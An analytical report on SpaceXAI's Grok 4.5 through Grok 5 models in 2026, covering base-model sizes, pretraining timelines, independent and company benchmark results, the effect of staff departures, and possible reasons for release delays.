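Grok 4.6 has the same base as Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places both versions in one "1.5T-scale model family" with the same January cutoff. This contradicts tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, which described Grok 4.6's 1.5 trillion parameters as a big increase over Grok 4.5.

Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* put its size at 2.1 trillion parameters. It is probably the model of about 2 trillion parameters that Musk, on 17 July, expected to finish initial training the following week. If that run also took 26 to 95 days, it began between late April and late June.

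| Model | Base model | Pretraining began | Pretraining ended | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | V9, 1.5 trillion parameters | Probably February–April 2026 | By late May 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | V9 | Same run | Same run | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | New, 2.1 trillion | Probably April–June 2026 | Probably late July 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | Not public | Not public | Not public | In beta in early December 2026 |
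| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion, by Musk's statements | By June 2026, perhaps by early April | Not public | Unreleased in early December 2026 |

Grok 4.7 is the best available test of the smaller team because it is the only released Grok whose pretraining probably happened mostly after the exits that The Information counted. It is a fairly easy test, though, since the lab could have reused much of the V9 recipe for a model 40% larger.

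Neither base model was the lab's largest. In November 2025 Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which 凤凰网 described as double the size of the base behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. That implies the older base had about 3 trillion. The lab had trained it by early 2025, when most of the co-founders were still there. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a model is to train, since a smaller model trained on more text can need more compute. But no model released since the exits shows that the lab can still pretrain one as large as the base behind Grok 3 and Grok 4.

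Musk had reportedly scheduled Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion parameters, for early May, but the lab never released a version with that number. The lab may have had too few people to finish it, or may have decided that a model of that size was not worth finishing when V9 was only weeks away.

### How Grok 4.6 improved on the same base

Grok 4.6 came out five weeks after Grok 4.5. According to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, the lab developed Grok 4.6 from the Grok 4.5 checkpoint through more post-training and fine-tuning.

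According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the lab first gave the model a longer period of supplemental training on selected text, including engineering material and AI-written explanations of advanced technical subjects. Engineers then used Grok 4.5 to write new examples of good work for the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, and used other models to filter out the bad ones. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to tasks such as office work, web development, computer-aided design and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

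Much of this process needs little human labor. Grok 4.5 wrote examples that people might otherwise have written, and models did at least some of the checking. The lab also tests internally whether AI agents can do its engineers' work, using 29 tasks such as auditing training data and debugging training infrastructure. SpaceXAI has not published how much of that work it gives to agents, but automation is a plausible reason a lab that had lost dozens of researchers could release new versions so quickly.

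The supplemental stage also used "an improved optimizer and training recipe". Optimizers were Juntang Zhuang's specialty, and the lab reported this improvement after he had left. The lab did not name the optimizer or measure its effect separately, and could have developed it before the exits. Still, supplemental training requires many of the same skills as pretraining, so the lab evidently kept some of those skills.

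### Independent scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Grok 4 ranked first on the index in July 2025, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The lab then fell far behind. Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, scored only 38 on the version of the index in use that August.

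Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, tying SpaceXAI with OpenAI for second place behind Anthropic. The table also includes GDPval-AA, for which Artificial Analysis makes pairwise comparisons of models' office work, such as reports and spreadsheets, and converts the results into Elo ratings.

| Model | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | GDPval-AA v2 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (April) | 38 | 1085 |
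| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 1490 |
| Grok 4.5 (July) | 56 | 1526 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 1728 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 1741 |
| Grok 4.6 (August) | 61 | 1753 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 1849 |

The ratings give a rough comparison of the gap before and after May. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's top model before the summer, led Grok 4.3 by 405 points, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would win about 91% of direct comparisons. In August, Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 96 points, which means it would win about 63%. On the index, Grok 4.5 was six points behind Fable 5 in July, and Grok 4.6 was two points behind Opus 5 a month later.

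The lab lost most of its ground before the news of the exits and regained most of it in the three months afterward. Judging by the departures alone, one would expect the opposite. The V9 dates largely explain this pattern, because the lab had done much of the work behind the recovery by May.

The older models had also begun to improve. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.3 scored 321 points higher than Grok 4.20 on an earlier version of GDPval-AA, though it used about 44% more output tokens to run the index.

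Grok 4.6 was cheap for its quality. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5 and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On long office projects, it took about half as many turns as Opus 5 and used about a quarter as many input tokens. Using fewer input tokens saves customers money because they pay for an agent's input as well as its output.

But some of the gain over Grok 4.5 came from doing more work per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $0.31 per task for Grok 4.5 in July and $0.84 for Grok 4.6 in August. Standard token prices had not changed, but the price of cached input, text the system has recently processed and can reuse, rose from 30 to 50 cents per million tokens. Even if all the spending had gone on cached input, that would explain only a 1.7-fold increase, and the actual increase was 2.7-fold. Unless the mix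 of tests also changed, the newer model must have used considerably more tokens.

Grok 4.6 was also much better at some kinds of work than others. Artificial Analysis found that it did best on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, rather than on reasoning questions with a fixed answer. ApX's *Grok 4.6* listed it in 65th place on Text Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. The list counts some models several times at different settings, but the contrast with its agentic results is still large. That contrast is consistent with a lab putting most of its effort into reinforcement learning and coding data. It is harder to tell whether a stronger base model would have done much better in conversation, because voters also respond to style.

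Grok 4.7 is harder to compare because Artificial Analysis changed the index twice that autumn. ApX listed Grok 4.6 at 44 on a harder version in early September, and Grok 4.7 reportedly scored 46 later that month. If both scores come from the same version, the new base model and longer reinforcement learning together added only about two points.

By December the index had become harder again. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives that model a score of 31, at $4.68 per task, compared with a median score of 43 for comparable models. The new tests halved the model's score, though the model itself had not become worse. But it had also fallen behind other models. In August it was among the best available, and less than four months later it was below the middle of its price group. A lab has to keep producing better models to hold its place, so a slow loss of pretraining ability could eventually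 matter more than good results in one summer.

### The company's own comparisons

SpaceXAI published many more results with each release. Outside firms such as Mercor, Datacurve and Vals AI ran a large share of the tests, which makes the results more reliable than purely internal figures. The company still chose which results to publish, and small changes in method could greatly raise or lower Grok's standing.

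SWE-Marathon is a benchmark of very long programming jobs. In its July model card, SpaceXAI reported 29% for Grok 4.5, ahead of every other model tested, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 26%. For the August card, the lab used a revised version of the benchmark and ran each competitor in its own company's agent software. Grok 4.5 stayed at about 29%, but Opus 4.8 rose to 48.8%. Grok 4.6 scored 31.9%, behind five other models.

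Part of Grok 4.5's apparent strength at coding probably came from Grok Build, its developer's agent program, rather than the model. In the first version of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, each model ran in its own developer's agent program, and Grok 4.5 scored 62%. The second version ran every model in the same simple program, and Grok 4.5 dropped to 53%, while Opus 4.8 rose from 55.8% to 59%. Changes to the tasks could explain some of these differences.

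Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk had called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". This was roughly fair against Opus 4.8, which Grok 4.5 beat on some of the published coding tests and trailed by moderate margins on others. Opus 5 was out by mid-August, and Grok 4.5 was well behind it.

The August comparison was also close. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 on three of nine benchmarks, not counting the index. One of the three covered long office projects, where Grok led 1577 to 1574, a difference too small to be meaningful.

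Musk then predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Cursor's table for the launch compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in the meantime:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
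| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 37.6% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Even by these figures, Grok 4.7 did not beat every model already out in August, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on DeepSWE and HealthBench. It beat the newer Fable 5.1 on three of the six tests shown here but scored 20 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

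The table also overstates the new version's progress, because it mostly compares Grok 4.7 at extra-high effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort. Grok 4.6 had already scored 60% on EEBench at extra-high effort, so the real gain there was about 4 points rather than 11. DeepSWE is a fairer comparison, because both versions ran at high effort. Grok 4.7 gained about 6 points on it, half the 12-point gain from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, which had the same base.

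The new base model did not produce an obvious leap, but this doesn't mean that the pretraining run went badly. A larger base model usually gives smaller, broader improvements than post-training aimed at particular tasks. The score on HealthBench, which depends heavily on medical knowledge, rose by 8 points. The reinforcement learning run was also longer, so the new base model's share of the gain is unknown.

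Cursor charged the same price per token for Grok 4.7 as for Grok 4.6. Musk had promised that Grok 4.7 would use tokens more efficiently, but it used more than Grok 4.6 on the same tasks. Each task on Cursor's hardest coding benchmark took Grok 4.7 about 90,000 tokens and 110 steps, and cost $10.19.

### Grok 5 and the slowdown in the autumn

In late June Musk said the lab would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. By early December it had released only two new base models, V9 and the one behind Grok 4.7. No new main version had appeared for 11 weeks, whereas the summer releases came five or six weeks apart.

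Grok 5 was much later. At the end of 2025, Musk planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. He said it would understand text, images, audio and live video, and gave it a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence.

In April Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once. The smallest had 1 trillion parameters, according to gentic.news, and the two largest had 6 trillion and 10 trillion. Musk has not said which of those two will become Grok 5. SpaceX told investors on 1 June that Grok 5 was in training, but in August Musk was still describing what data it would learn from. The lab may have planned to add SpaceX's engineering records late in the run, or it may have abandoned an early attempt and started again, though no public evidence confirms a restart.

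On 10 November a user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 would beat Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said it would not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should beat it but might need another two or three months, which would put its release in January or February 2027, roughly a year late.

Grok 4.5 came out about six weeks after V9 finished pretraining, and Grok 4.7 about eight weeks after its run probably ended. At that pace, Grok 5 would have to finish pretraining by about the end of December to come out in February, as forecast. A model several times larger could easily need more time for post-training, since each attempt at a task takes more compute. By early December, possible samples from a newer Anthropic model were circulating online, so beating Opus 5.5 might no longer be enough to take the lead.

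### Voice, coding and world models

The leaders of the voice, coding and world-model groups all left in the first half of May, and the groups fared quite differently afterward.

The voice group kept releasing new versions of its main model. Version 1.0 had launched in April, version 2.0 followed on 5 August, and version 3.0 on 14 October. The gap between versions fell from more than three months to ten weeks. Version numbers are little indication of quality, but the group clearly kept working without its former leader. The losses in pretraining may have affected it less because a voice model can be much smaller than the main Grok.

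The lab's coding work also went well, with much outside help. The lab released a Grok Build model to software developers on 29 May. Three days later, it added Cursor's Composer 2.5 model to its coding tool, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Composer gave customers another option while the lab was still training Grok 4.5.

By July, Grok 4.5 running in Grok Build scored about the same as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex on Artificial Analysis' coding-agent index, but below Fable 5 in Claude Code. This was a big improvement, but it fell short of Musk's March forecast that the lab would overtake its competitors in coding by midyear. In *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, Peers credited the partnership with Cursor for the progress.

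On 14 July the researcher Tinh Dang reported that Grok Build, the company's coding product, was uploading users' entire code repositories, including passwords and files they had told it not to open. The company turned off the uploads the same day, and Musk promised to delete the data. The company published the tool's source code two days later. A rushed or understaffed team is more likely to miss such a problem, but well-staffed companies have privacy failures too.

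The lab's work on world models produced the fewest visible results. The lab is not known to have released an AI-generated game by early December, weeks before Musk's deadline. The loss of the group's leader in May probably contributed, but the November cuts to the Imagine video team suggest that management had also stopped prioritizing this work.

### Explanations for the delays

Musk's dates were unreliable before, during and after the exits, so a missed date is weak evidence of any new problem.

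| Version | Expected release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-June 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | About 7 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | Early September 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Unreleased in early December 2026 |

The first three delays were short. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) cited a memo, reported by The Information, that attributed part of the Grok 4.5 delay to efficiency work. Companies often hold back a model for a few days or weeks for such reasons. Only the Grok 5 delay is long enough to need a larger explanation.

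The departures that followed the merger can't explain why Grok 5 missed its original date. To release it by the end of March, the lab needed to finish pretraining by early February, before most of the people The Information counted had left. The 6-trillion-parameter model was still in training in April. Either the plan was unrealistic from the start or the run had problems while most of the team was still there.

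Lost staff could explain more of the delay after April. A 6-trillion-parameter run depends more on experienced people than a 2.1-trillion-parameter run, because less of the old training recipe carries over. Grok 4.7 arrived about two weeks late, while Grok 5 slipped by most of a year, which is consistent with a team that could repeat familiar work but struggled with a new task.

But the same contrast would appear if the main constraint were compute. If a 6-trillion-parameter model uses the same share of its parameters for each token as V9, training it on the same amount of text takes four times as much compute. Larger models usually need more text as well, and training on four times as much text would take 16 times as much compute. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, the two multiples are about 7 and 44. Training that took one month for V9 could therefore take more than a year for these larger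 models on the same chips. SpaceX had many more chips than V9 used, but it also rented many of them out. Its agreements with Anthropic alone covered about 325,000. Low utilization would have made the shortage worse.

The software rewrite probably began too late to cause the original delay, but it could have added to the delay later. Engineers writing new training software had less time for the current run, and the lab may have preferred to wait for better tools before starting months of training on its largest model.

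### Explanations for the gains

V9 was about three times as large as the model it replaced, which is the simplest explanation for the jump from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. Better data probably helped too. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* describes V9 as enriched with Cursor data and optimized for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The reinforcement learning stage covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering, which is consistent with the strong agentic scores.

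Musk's overhaul may deserve some of the credit. The new managers released three versions in 11 weeks, whereas the lab had gone from July 2025 to the following July without a comparable advance. They also concentrated on coding and office work, where the gains were largest. But two of those versions were built on V9, and much of V9's design probably dates from before Nicolls took over in April.

The scores also can't show how well Grok would have done if the people who left had stayed. A full pretraining team might have made the 2.1-trillion-parameter base better or finished it sooner, and the lab would still have had Cursor's data and the same chips. Grok 4.7's modest gain over Grok 4.6 is consistent with such a loss, but it would also be an ordinary result for a base model with only 40% more parameters.
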